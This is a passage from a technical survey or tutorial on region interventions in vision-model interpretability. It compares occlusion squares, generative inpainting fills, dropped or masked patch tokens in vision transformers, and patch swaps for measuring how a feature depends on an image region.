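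### A soft-edged occluder on an image encoder

A recent example of occlusion on internal activations comes from neuroscience. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, trained an image encoder to produce a 16 × 64 map of values that matches a map computed from the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. To find out which parts of an image shape the encoder's map, they slid a soft spot over the image, 2 pixels at a time. For a spot centred at c, the mask is

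$$m(u) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u - c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 4 \text{ pixels}$$

and the fill is the mean brightness of the surrounding window. They chose this shape to avoid artificial edges. For each position, they measured how much the encoder's map changed, either by the angle between the old and new values or by an index of structural similarity. They then averaged the changes at each pixel as in the formula for M(u), but weighted each one by how strongly the spot had covered that pixel.

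They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and counted the connected areas above 0.6. Images had about six such areas on average, with a mean size of 148 pixels. Together, these areas cover about 5 percent of a 68 × 270 image, which suggests that the model's output depends mostly on a few small regions.

The rescaling weakens that conclusion because every map reaches 1 somewhere, so even an image in which no region mattered much would yield at least one "informative" area. The soft edge also leaves some of the covered content visible. Only the centre pixel is fully replaced by the fill. Four pixels away, 39 percent of the original contrast remains, and eight pixels away, 86 percent. A spot with a flat middle and a soft rim would remove more content without bringing back the hard edge.

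Wang and colleagues also measure the whole map at once, and *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023) does the same by comparing feature vectors from the last layer before the classifier. Such distances show that the representation changed, but not which feature changed or whether it rose or fell. For a single feature, a researcher would keep the soft spot and replace the distance with the region effect.

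### How large the occluder should be

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, used class scores to show that the covering square can be too small or too large. They placed a tennis ball on a black 224 × 224 image and slid squares of five sizes over it. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because enough of the ball always stayed visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the square and became larger than the ball.

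The growth follows from geometry. If any overlap changes the score, a square of width p that moves one pixel at a time across an object of width w changes the score at w + p − 1 positions. A 19-pixel ball therefore appears 23 pixels wide with a 5-pixel square and 71 pixels wide with a 53-pixel square. Averaging over all the squares that cover each pixel widens the mark to w + 2(p − 1) pixels, or 123 pixels for the larger square. These widths are upper limits because a slight overlap may not change the score.

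Researchers have often chosen the patch size by eye. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a popular gradient-based heatmap, compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and favours 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the main subject of the image stands out only with the larger patches. When Bansal and colleagues changed the width of a 53-pixel square by one pixel, the maps looked nearly the same, but the error in locating the object varied by about 10 percent of its average.

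The right size also depends on what else could keep the feature active. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as an estimate from a single combination, the whole image minus one patch. A small square therefore misses redundancy. In the earlier example of two identical eyes, suppose each eye is 20 pixels wide, with 20 pixels between them. No square narrower than 60 pixels can cover both, so every smaller one has an effect of zero. A 60-pixel square brings the activation down from 8.0 to zero, but it also covers the bridge of the nose, and the map doesn't separate the effect of the eyes from that of the bridge. If the eyes belonged to two dogs at opposite ends of the photograph, only a square covering most of the image would show that the feature depends on them.

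It therefore makes sense to run the search with several square sizes and compare the maps. If a large square has an effect where small ones do not, the researcher can test combinations of small patches inside it, such as covering both eyes but leaving the nose visible. If the activation still falls to zero, covering the eyes is enough to cause the drop.

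## Filling a region with generated content

Covering both eyes with flat colour produces a face with two blank squares, which rarely appears in a model's training data. A generative fill replaces the eyes with something plausible, such as closed eyelids or sunglasses. The fill comes from an inpainter, a model that completes a missing part of an image to fit the surrounding pixels.

### Averaging over fills

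Many different contents could fit the same hole, so the region effect becomes an average over them. Write x_{∖R} for the image outside the region and p(v | x_{∖R}) for the distribution of contents that could occupy the region given those surroundings. Then

$$\bar\Delta_k(x; R) = a_k(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p(v \mid x_{\setminus R})}\left[a_k(x_{R \leftarrow v})\right] \approx a_k(x) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} a_k(x_{R \leftarrow v_s})$$

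The true distribution is unknown, so the researcher draws S fills from the inpainter instead, runs the model on each and averages the activations. Averaging the fills first and running the model once would not work, because the mean of many plausible fills is blurry.

Suppose the original activation is 8.0 and five fills give activations of 0.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 7.0. Their mean is 2.0, so the effect is 6.0, with a standard error of about 1.3. The fifth fill is worth inspecting before reporting the average, because the inpainter may have drawn the eyes again.

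### Sampled patches and early inpainters

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied this average to convolutional networks. They slid a 10 × 10 pixel window over the image and drew ten fills at each position from a multivariate normal distribution, conditioned on the pixels in a surrounding 14 × 14 patch. For comparison, they filled the window with patches cut from the same position in other images, which ignores the surroundings. With the conditional fills, the maps of class evidence concentrated more on the object. Patches from other images gave too much weight to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours.

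They also measured hidden units by computing a map for every unit in several GoogLeNet channels and averaging the maps within each channel. One channel in a middle layer responded mostly to animals' eyes, and another mostly to the background. A normal distribution over such small patches can do little more than continue a colour or an edge, so these fills were probably closer to a blur than to a different object.

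Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used an inpainter, a neural network trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. They measured only class scores. They searched for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the class score high when the inpainter fills in everything else, instead of sliding a window across the image.

Chang and colleagues had mixed results with the inpainter. One measure crops the image to the chosen pixels and gives a lower, better score when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. The inpainter scored −0.021, against 0.73 to 0.84 for mean colour, blur and noise. But with the inpainter, a box drawn around the chosen pixels failed to match the labelled object in 57.0 percent of images, the highest error among the six fills they compared. They did not expect a close match, because a few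 pixels can be enough to preserve the classifier's score.

Another test in the paper filled random regions of 1,000 images with generated or plain content. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with generated fills, which the paper attributes to the images looking more natural. The inpainter may also have raised the probability by redrawing missing parts of the object.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) adds the same inpainter to three existing methods, including the sliding occluder and LIME, again to explain class scores. Its clearest evidence comes from squares placed outside the object's bounding box. Over 1,000 images, a 53-pixel grey square there changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square, so more than half of the grey square's effect there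 seems to have come from the grey itself. Inpainting improved the maps only slightly. The error in locating the object fell from 41.9 to 38.95 percent for the sliding occluder and from 28.05 to 26.55 percent for LIME.

They also filled the outlines of 1,000 birds and counted how often a classifier still gave the right label:

| Fill inside the bird's outline | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
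| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting removed more of the evidence for the bird than blur or grey did. Noise gave the lowest figure, but a bird-shaped patch of noise can also push the classifier towards another class, so a low figure does not prove that the noise only removed evidence for the bird.

The same inpainter did badly at the opposite task, in which Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and had the inpainter draw the background. It pasted feathers and beaks into the scenery. Chang and colleagues had relied on this task, and a test of sufficiency also requires it.

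### Removing an object with a current inpainter

Most current inpainters are diffusion models. They start with random noise in the hole and remove it step by step, guided by the surrounding pixels and usually by a text prompt. A different random seed gives different starting noise, and so a different fill. For an internal feature, the procedure is as follows:

1. Mark the region. For a whole object, a segmentation model can draw the outline.
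2. Widen the mask by a margin, so that no rim of the object survives.
3. Choose the prompt. Without one, the inpainter relies on the surroundings alone. A prompt can describe the wanted background or ask for the object's removal.
4. Generate several fills with different seeds, at the size of the original image.
5. Check that the object is gone, and discard failures by a rule chosen before measuring the feature.
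6. Run the model on the remaining images and subtract their average activation from the original one.

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) followed most of these steps in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* to make 1,306 edited versions of 307 photographs, but they made only one edit per object. They merged masks that had the same label and lay less than 30 pixels apart, so that candles arranged in a heart counted as one object. They discarded masks covering more than 30 percent of the image, widened the rest with a 24 × 24 pixel kernel, and asked the image editor Nano Banana 2 to remove only the marked object. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a 13 × 13 kernel and gives the inpainter a square crop around the object with 40 percent extra context.

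People still need to do the check in step 5. Wen and colleagues had two annotators compare each edited image with its original, and reviewed every image that either annotator flagged. For driving scenes, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) also rejects edits that leave other evidence of the object or a substantial artifact.

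Automatic detectors are unreliable for checking whether part of an object has been removed. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from the object in each of 452 photographs. The detector OWLv2 reported the part in 85.8 percent of the originals and still reported it in 74.1 percent of the edited images.

### Tests on neurons and vision-language models

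In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used object removal to test labels for individual neurons. Their method proposes a label for a neuron, such as "volcano", by generating images of candidate concepts and measuring how strongly each image activates the neuron. To test the labels, they took photographs that strongly activated neurons in the last pooling layer of a ResNet-50 and instructed an image editor to remove the labelled concept. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation to nearly zero. Altering or removing a barometer lowered a third neuron's activation.

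These are selected examples. The editor worked without a mask, so it could change anything in the picture, and in some other images it left the object in place or altered unrelated content. It also sometimes changed the image's resolution, and Zaigrajew and colleagues found that this alone could lower activations. A resolution change is unlikely to explain the near-total drops for the volcano and the train, but it might explain a partial drop.

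Most recent experiments of this kind measure what vision-language models write, not their features. Wen and colleagues compared descriptions of each scene before and after removing an object, and identified the object whose removal changed the description most. Nineteen models picked the same object as people did in 57 to 65 percent of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73 percent. To check whether the image editor had caused this gap, Wen and colleagues regenerated all 1,306 images with a different type of inpainter, and the gap remained. Researchers can use the same check on a feature, since two different types of inpainter are less likely to share a bias that affects it.

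Realistic fills may not solve the problem of artifacts. *What Do They See?* (2026), which removes objects from driving scenes, argues that with photorealistic inpainting, changes in a model's output reflect the missing object and not the rendering. However, Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish edited from original photographs using the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. From the second layer on, the classifiers ranked an edited image above an original 89 to 94 percent of the time.

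The model may have responded to the missing part or to traces of editing. When Luo and colleagues trained classifiers on image tokens, one that read a box far from the part did as well as one that read the part's own location (0.734 against 0.727 on the same measure), so the classifiers may have detected traces of editing. A generative editor had redrawn 64 percent of the edited images in full and changed the resolution of most of those. But attention could also have carried information about the missing part to the distant box, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. If the traces are real, even a realistic fill could cause an out-of-distribution artifact.

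### How inpainting goes wrong

An inpainter sometimes puts the original object back. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) finds that earlier methods often rebuild it from the shape of the mask, since a dog-shaped hole suggests that a dog was there. The feature then stays active and the region effect shrinks. A looser mask, such as a rectangle, reveals less about the object's shape but removes more of the background.

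Inpainting can also add new objects to the region, and according to *CrimEdit* (2025), ordinary inpainters often do this. An added object can hide a real effect by activating the feature, or exaggerate the effect by suppressing the feature. Running the inpainter with several seeds helps when the added objects vary, but not when it keeps adding the same kind of object.

In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion to refill the centre of photographs and compared captions before and after. In one example, "a man in a blue shirt" became "a woman in a blue shirt". The attention of a vision transformer's class token also changed more inside the filled area than outside, and the change was largest in later layers. Features in those layers may therefore be the most affected by invented details, although part of the change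 must come from losing the original content.

Removing an object can leave its shadows and reflections behind because they lie outside its outline. *OSOR* (2026) shows an object-removal method that leaves both, and *OmniPaint* (2025) shows reflections in glass that remain after other methods remove the objects. In the driving scenes, the red glare of a taillight sometimes remained after the vehicle was removed. A feature for cars could stay active on that glare, which would make the region effect small and wrongly suggest that the car did not matter.

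The researcher can extend the mask over an object's shadow, but *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025) reports that ordinary inpainters then often change the background too. Removing an object's effects on its surroundings also changes what the experiment tests. When Wen and colleagues removed a television, the pink glow of its LED light disappeared from the wall. If a feature for pink light then stopped activating, the cause would be the change to the wall, not the removal of the screen.

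Inpainting can change pixels far from the mask. Stable Diffusion and many later inpainters compress the image into a smaller grid of numbers, fill the hole in that grid, and decode the result into pixels. Compression loses fine detail, so small text or texture elsewhere in the picture can come back altered. Passing the unedited image through the same encoder and decoder provides a control for this loss. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask undoes these changes, but it can leave a seam, and it restores any shadow that the inpainter removed there.

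### When the surroundings predict the region

Even a flawless inpainter can hide a real dependence. Suppose a feature's activation is 8.0 when a keyboard is visible and 0.0 otherwise. A photograph shows a desk with a monitor, a mouse and a keyboard, and the researcher masks the keyboard. A keyboard is the most likely thing to find there, so the inpainter draws a new one in 80 percent of its fills. The average activation is 6.4 and the region effect only 1.6, although the feature depends entirely on what is in that region. In general, if the object returns in a share q of the fills,

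$$\bar\Delta_k = (1 - q)\,\Delta_{\text{absent}} + q\,\Delta_{\text{returned}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the average effects over fills without the object and with it.

Zintgraf and colleagues note that under conditional sampling, a region counts as relevant only if it matters to the prediction and is hard to predict from its neighbours. They regard this as an advantage because predictable pixels are redundant. Chang and colleagues likewise criticise plain fills for ignoring the relationships between parts of an image. Conditional sampling is reasonable for measuring how much information a region adds to its surroundings, but it is the wrong way to measure whether a feature depends on the region, because the feature is computed from the region's actual pixels, even when they are predictable.

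The resulting error is mostly to understate how much a feature depends on the region. A feature that takes no input from the region shows zero effect under any fill that stays inside the mask, so a large average effect is still evidence that the feature depends on those pixels. A small average effect may mean only that the pixels were predictable from their surroundings.

One response is to make the inpainter leave the object out. Prompting is the easiest method, but *CrimEdit* reports that prompting with "empty" or "background" often fails to keep objects from returning. Models trained for removal do better because their training data pairs images with and without an object. *OmniEraser* (2025) was trained on more than 100,000 samples taken from video to remove objects together with their shadows and reflections. *OSOR* still finds occasional residues and unintended content in the output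 of such models. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) instead prompts the inpainter to draw a specific replacement that rarely occurs with the rest of the scene. This prevents the original from returning, but the feature being tested may respond to the replacement.

Discarding fills in which the object reappears has the same aim, but it changes the estimated quantity from the full average to Δ_absent, which is 8.0 for the keyboard. Only one fill in five is usable, so each usable fill takes about five generations. Fills have to be discarded by looking at the image, not the activation.

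Forced absence loses some of the naturalness that made inpainting attractive, especially when the surroundings strongly predict the missing content. A bicycle without a handlebar, for example, looks stranger than a desk without a keyboard. Annotators who did not know which photographs Luo and colleagues had edited gave the edited ones an average artifact score of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for the originals.

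A small effect can also be a correct result when the inpainter has successfully removed the part. Luo and colleagues asked nine vision-language models whether a part was visible in original photographs and in copies with that part removed. The models answered correctly for 94 to 100 percent of the originals, but recognised that the part was gone in only 40 to 70 percent of the edited copies. These were written answers, but a handlebar feature could likewise stay active because the model infers the handlebar from the rest of the bicycle. Reporting activations separately for fills with and without a handlebar distinguishes this case from one in which the inpainter drew the handlebar again.

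## Dropping patch tokens

Any fill, however realistic, gives the model new content to process. A vision transformer doesn't need a fill because its attention layers accept sequences of any length, so a researcher can delete a region's patch tokens and run the model on the rest.

### Deleting tokens from the sequence

Jain and colleagues describe the procedure for class predictions. Adapted to an internal feature, it is as follows:

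1. Cut the whole image into patches and turn each one into a token.
2. Add to every token the vector that marks its position.
3. Delete the region's tokens, but keep the class token.
4. Pass the shorter sequence through the attention layers.
5. Read the feature at the class token or at a surviving patch token, and subtract its activation from the original one.

The researcher has to add the position vectors before deleting patch tokens. A patch in the bottom row then keeps its position even if half of the image above it is gone. Numbering the remaining tokens once the others are deleted would give every patch after the gap the wrong position.

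Dropping tokens requires no fill colour, so the results cannot vary with that choice as they did for LIME on a convolutional network. However, a token is either present or absent, so the dropped region cannot have soft edges. Jain and colleagues therefore could not combine token dropping with Fong and Vedaldi's method, which tunes a mask with values between 0 and 1.

### Attention after a drop

A token's attention weights sum to one over the tokens that are present, so when some tokens disappear, the weights on the others grow in proportion. Let α_i be the share of its attention that token i gave to the region R. After the drop,

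$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_{r \in R} A_{ir}$$

This is exact only for the first layer after the drop, because in later layers the queries and keys have changed as well. If a token spreads its attention evenly over 196 patches, dropping one patch raises each remaining weight by about 0.5 percent, and dropping half of the patches doubles each remaining weight.

A blacked-out patch still has a key and a value, so it still receives some attention. In an invented example, a token attends to a dog's face, some grass and a ball. The exponentials of its attention scores for them are 5, 3 and 2, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Their value vectors have components of 8.0, 0.0 and 2.0 along the feature's direction. If the ball's patch is blacked out, its exponential becomes 4 and its component becomes 0.0.

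| Edit to the ball | Weight on face | Weight on grass | Weight on ball's token | Added to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| Token dropped | 0.63 | 0.38 | none | 5.0 |
| Patch blacked out | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Token set to zero | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 4.0 |

The ball contributes 0.4 of the original 4.4. Dropping it nevertheless raises the total, because most of the attention it received shifts to the dog's face. Blacking it out lowers the total by 1.1, mostly because the black patch draws attention away from the face.

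In general, the effect of a drop on what token i receives is

$$\alpha_i\,(m_R - m_{\text{rest}})$$

where m_R and m_rest are the average scores of the region and of everything else, weighted by token i's attention. In the example this is 0.2 × (2.0 − 5.0) = −0.6. A drop therefore compares the region with the rest of what the token attends to. A negative effect may mean only that the region carried less of the feature than its surroundings did, not that it suppressed the feature.

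### Masks, means and noise

Several related edits keep the sequence at its full length. Attention masking sets the scores of the region's tokens to a large negative number before the softmax in every layer, so that the other tokens give them no weight. The result for those other tokens is the same as after a drop. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, also tried masking after the softmax. This removes the region's attention weights without redistributing them, so the weights in the example sum to only 0.8.

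Setting a token to zero removes its content but leaves the token in the sequence. If we ignore normalisation and learned offsets, a zero vector gets an attention score of 0. The exponential of 0 is 1, so the token still receives a ninth of the attention in the example.

Other edits replace the token with a standard vector, either a learned mask token or the mean of many image tokens. A mean token is meant to look typical, but it is shorter than image tokens usually are because it averages many different vectors, and a block of identical tokens is also unusual.

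Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, compared such edits in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B on 100 yes-or-no questions. They removed all the image tokens and measured how far the answer probabilities then were from those of a run on the text alone. The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree, was 0.37 for attention masking, 1.38 for a mean token and 1.45 for a learned padding token. (Tokens taken from black, grey or blurred images did worse still.)

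This is good evidence for attention masking in a language model, which can run without an image and so be compared with a run where the image is truly absent. A vision encoder has no such reference. The choice of edit mattered less when comparing samples. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues scored how strongly each answer relied on the text instead of the image, and every other edit ranked the samples much as attention masking did, with rank correlations of at least 0.947.

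Adding noise disturbs a token without fully removing its content. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to every image token in five models. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the clean tokens. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects fell to chance, about 50 percent. They then restored single components from the clean run to see which brought back the correct answer.

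To intervene on a region, the researcher would add noise only to that region's tokens and average over several draws. With noise at three standard deviations, a tenth of each token's variance still comes from the original content, and the token's spread grows about 3.2-fold. A change in the feature may come from this increase in the vectors' size.

### Fitting a region to the patch grid

Dropping tokens removes whole patches, but a region's edges rarely line up with the patch grid. For example, a square 40 pixels wide covers 1,600 pixels. On a grid of 16-pixel patches, it is two and a half patches wide, so it touches three or four columns and three or four rows, depending on its position.

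| Columns × rows touched | Tokens dropped | Pixels removed | Multiple of the square's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 2,304 | 1.44 |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 3,072 | 1.92 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 2.56 |

Jain and colleagues drop every token that the square touches, which guarantees that none of its content remains. This also removes up to 2,496 pixels outside the square, and a feature that depends on those pixels will seem to depend on the square. Dropping only the tokens that lie entirely inside the square leaves part of it in place, because this removes between one and four tokens, or at most 1,024 of the square's 1,600 pixels.

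Moving the square by a few pixels can therefore change the measured effect even if the feature's evidence stays inside it. Defining the region as a set of whole patches is safer. The patches can be large in vision-language models that merge tokens. InternVL-3.5, for example, represents a 448-pixel tile with 16 × 16 tokens, so each token covers 28 × 28 pixels.

### Dropping tokens in later layers

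Dropping a region's tokens at the input removes the region's content before any other token can absorb it, while dropping them in a later layer removes only what is still in those tokens. In the earlier example of the pill and the bare floor, the floor token takes 6.0 units of the feature from the pill in an attention layer. If the researcher drops the pill at the input, the floor token never receives those units. If the researcher drops it after that layer, the activation at the floor stays at 6.0.

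Repeating the drop at successive layers can show roughly where information from the region moves to other tokens. A large effect at the input and almost none at layer 10 would mean that the other tokens already carried the information the feature depends on by layer 10, not that the region was irrelevant.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) ran a related test on LLaVA-1.5, which feeds the output of CLIP's image encoder into a language model. They blocked attention from an object's tokens and their neighbours to the last token of the prompt, where the answer appears. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect on accuracy. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82 percent of its original level, and blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 67 percent. Much of the information may therefore have reached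 the answer through other tokens, although the model could also have guessed some answers from context.

Dropping a token also removes the feature's value at that token. If a researcher tested the "Despair" feature by dropping the patch of floor where it peaks, the maximum over the remaining tokens would fall simply because the highest value is gone.

Dropping tokens can also change a feature's mean activation when the feature itself has not changed. If a feature has an activation of 8.0 at one of 196 tokens and zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.0408. Dropping nine of the other tokens raises the mean to 0.0428, an increase of 5 percent. Computing both the original and the edited readout over only the surviving tokens avoids this, as does using the class token. Attention masking returns a value at the masked token, but that value still reflects the patch's own content.

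### Object tokens in vision-language models

Most experiments that remove the tokens of whole objects measure a vision-language model's answers, not its features. They also remove the tokens after the image encoder has finished, when attention has already mixed information between patches.

Neo and colleagues replaced tokens with the mean image token and counted how often LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning an object it had mentioned. Replacing the object's own tokens, 12.6 on average, had this effect in 33 percent of cases. Also replacing the ring of adjacent tokens, for an average total of 33.4, raised the figure to 72 percent. Replacing 40 random tokens had the effect in 2 percent of cases. The object-token percentages are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests a sample of only 39 images, but LLaVA-Phi showed a similar rise, from 47 to 83 percent.

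Neo and colleagues had kept only images in which the model failed to identify the object once noise covered its pixels. After the token edit, the model could often still name the object in these images, probably because the encoder had spread information about it to neighbouring tokens. Imprecise outlines may also have left parts of the object outside the chosen patches.

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the design on 2,248 objects with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5. They counted a token as part of an object if it overlapped the object by at least one pixel, and asked each model to list the objects in the image.

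| Tokens replaced with a mean token | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Object without its outer ring | 55.3% | 65.5% | 81.9% |
| Whole object | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Object and one surrounding ring | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Random 8 percent of all tokens | 56.6% | 63.9% | 83.1% |

The figures are the share of objects that the models named correctly. Removing only the inner tokens, those the object fills completely, changed almost nothing, so a researcher who counted only these tokens as part of the object might have concluded that the object hardly mattered. This is partly because small objects have no inner tokens. For larger objects, the outer ring seems to be enough, which is another case of redundancy.

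InternVL has another form of redundancy because it processes a small version of the whole image alongside enlarged tiles. Removing the object from only the small version lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and removing it from only the tiles lowered it by 6.6, but removing it from both lowered it by 50.1. A region intervention on such a model therefore has to remove every copy of the region.

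*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) applies the same kind of replacement to questions about where two objects are relative to each other. It removes each object's tokens separately and, as a control, removes an equal number of random tokens.

### Background tokens that hold other information

A token's position in the image does not fully determine what information it carries. In some vision transformers, a few patch tokens have much larger norms, or lengths, than the rest. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Timothée Darcet and colleagues, who found that about 2 percent of DINOv2's patch tokens have these high norms and that they tend to appear in plain background. Darcet and colleagues hypothesised that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the whole image, so they added register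 tokens, which belong to no patch and give the model a separate place for such information.

If the hypothesis is right, dropping a background token can suppress a feature whose evidence lies elsewhere in the image. Suppose a sky token has collected evidence of a dog, so that it and the dog patch's own token both score 10 on a dog feature, while all other tokens score 0. If the class token gives 0.6 of its attention to the sky token, 0.1 to the dog token and 0.3 to the rest, the feature's activation is 7.0. Dropping the sky token at this layer raises the dog token's share of attention to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, but the activation falls to 2.5.

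Dropping the same patch at the input could have a much smaller effect, because the model might collect the evidence in another background token instead. A researcher can also fill the patch with different sky. If the feature stays active after that edit but not after the drop, it probably depends on the token as a place to hold information rather than on the sky it shows.

Varma and colleagues tested register tokens and high-norm patch tokens with SAEs trained on layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, with and without registers. They set the five most active latents to zero, decoded the result back into the model, and compared the original and edited patch representations. Similarity fell by 48.17 percent for register latents and by 0.31 percent for latents from high-norm patch tokens.

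Removing the five least active latents gave almost the same fall, 47.05 percent, so the register result does not depend on particular features. When Varma and colleagues replaced whole registers with their mean, the first replacement lowered the similarity by about 0.01, but a second brought it down abruptly to about 0.50. They conclude that the model can do without one of its four registers. Testing registers one at a time would therefore miss their importance.

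The tiny effect for high-norm patches is only weak evidence against the idea that background tokens are often essential. Varma and colleagues removed latents, not entire patch tokens. They also selected the 2.37 percent of tokens with the largest norms, a rule that picks some tokens even in a model without true outliers. Earlier work had found such outliers in the largest DINOv2 models.

Replacing high-norm tokens with a mean also had little effect on vision-language models' answers. In Neo and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, at most 5 percent of correct answers became wrong, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues found changes of no more than 1.4 percentage points. But both groups replaced the tokens after the encoder had run, so the encoder had already used them to compute its own features.

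A region intervention should leave the class token and registers in place, since neither represents a region of the image. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) reports that masking them caused a massive drop in classification accuracy, and it excludes them from its masking tests.

### Searching for spurious correlations

Dropping one token at a time maps each patch's influence across the whole image without painting squares over it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* uses such maps to find images that a classifier gets right for the wrong reason, such as a watermark. The method drops each of the 196 tokens in turn and records the fall in the probability of the correct class. It then divides the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

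The study compared three transformers of the same design on 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for a model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO, which learns without labels, and 0.68 for MAE, which learns by reconstructing missing parts of images. Classes of small objects, such as space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls, had the highest averages. In a case study on mammograms, some influential patches lay outside the breast, for example in chest fat.

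These results measure class probabilities, but the same search works for a feature if the researcher records its activation at the class token. The search takes 196 runs per image in addition to the original one.

For small objects, chance alone skews the ratio towards the outside of the box. If an object covers 20 tokens, the largest fall inside the box comes from 20 candidates and the largest fall outside from 176, which may explain part of the pattern for small objects. Some boxes also cover only part of the object, as in a rapeseed field where the annotation marks a few plants. Finally, an influential background token may hold information about the object, in which case its influence is not a spurious correlation.

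Dropping tokens one at a time also misses redundancy. For the model trained on labels, masking the most influential token lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.06 on average, and masking the top twenty together lowered it by 0.20. A map with no strong peaks may therefore mean that many patches in the image can replace one another.

### Models trained on complete images

Most vision transformers are trained only on complete images, so a sequence with missing tokens differs from their training data even though it contains no artificial pixels. Covert and colleagues removed random patches and compared the class probabilities with those for the full image. When less than 25 percent of the patches were missing, most of the removal methods they tried changed the probabilities only slightly. When more were missing, the probabilities diverged from those for the full image unless they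 had fine-tuned the model on incomplete images.

Jain and colleagues concluded that retraining is unnecessary, because a vision transformer they retrained with half of its patches missing changed its predicted label about as often as the ordinary model when they dropped tokens. This is compatible with the stricter result of Covert and colleagues, since probabilities can shift a good deal before the top label changes. A feature's activation is also graded, so the result of Covert and colleagues is the better guide here.

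Fine-tuning is not a good solution for studying a particular feature. It changes the model's weights, so the feature may change, and an SAE trained on the original activations may no longer fit. The researcher can instead keep the number of dropped tokens small. Dropping 25 percent means dropping 49 of 196 tokens, which is enough to remove many objects. Showing a region alone usually requires dropping far more.

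The positions of the remaining patches also show the outline of the dropped region. When Covert and colleagues retrained classifiers on images without their most important patches, the classifiers seemed to use the shape and location of the holes, and this advantage disappeared when the researchers retrained them without position vectors. A model that has never trained on incomplete images can't have learned to do this, but its features could still respond to a dog-shaped gap.

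Deleting patch tokens can do more damage in the language model of a vision-language system. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the language model infers the rows of the image from the order of the tokens in the sequence. LLaVA has 24 tokens per row, so deleting three and closing the gap would shift every later patch three places to the left and move some into the row above. Attention masking avoids this because every token keeps its position.

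## Swapping patches between images

A swap replaces a region of one image, the recipient, with part of another, the donor, whereas dropping the region's tokens leaves a gap. Removing a red traffic light from a street scene tests whether a feature depends on the light, while replacing it with a green one tests whether the feature responds more strongly to red than to green.

The region effect keeps its formula, with the donor's content as the fill, but its value now depends on the choice of donor. In an invented example, a feature has an activation of 8.0 on the street scene:

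| Content of the region | Activation | Effect of replacing the red light |
|---|---|---|
| Red traffic light | 8.0 | none |
| Green traffic light | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Red balloon | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Sky | 0.5 | 7.5 |

A swap cannot reveal dependence on anything that the donor and recipient share. Red and green lights share a shape, a housing and a glow, so a researcher who tried only the green light might wrongly conclude that the region hardly matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar example for language models. Replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a sentence about which country the person leads helps to find the parts of the model that distinguish the two, but not the parts that respond to any political leader.

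### Two directions

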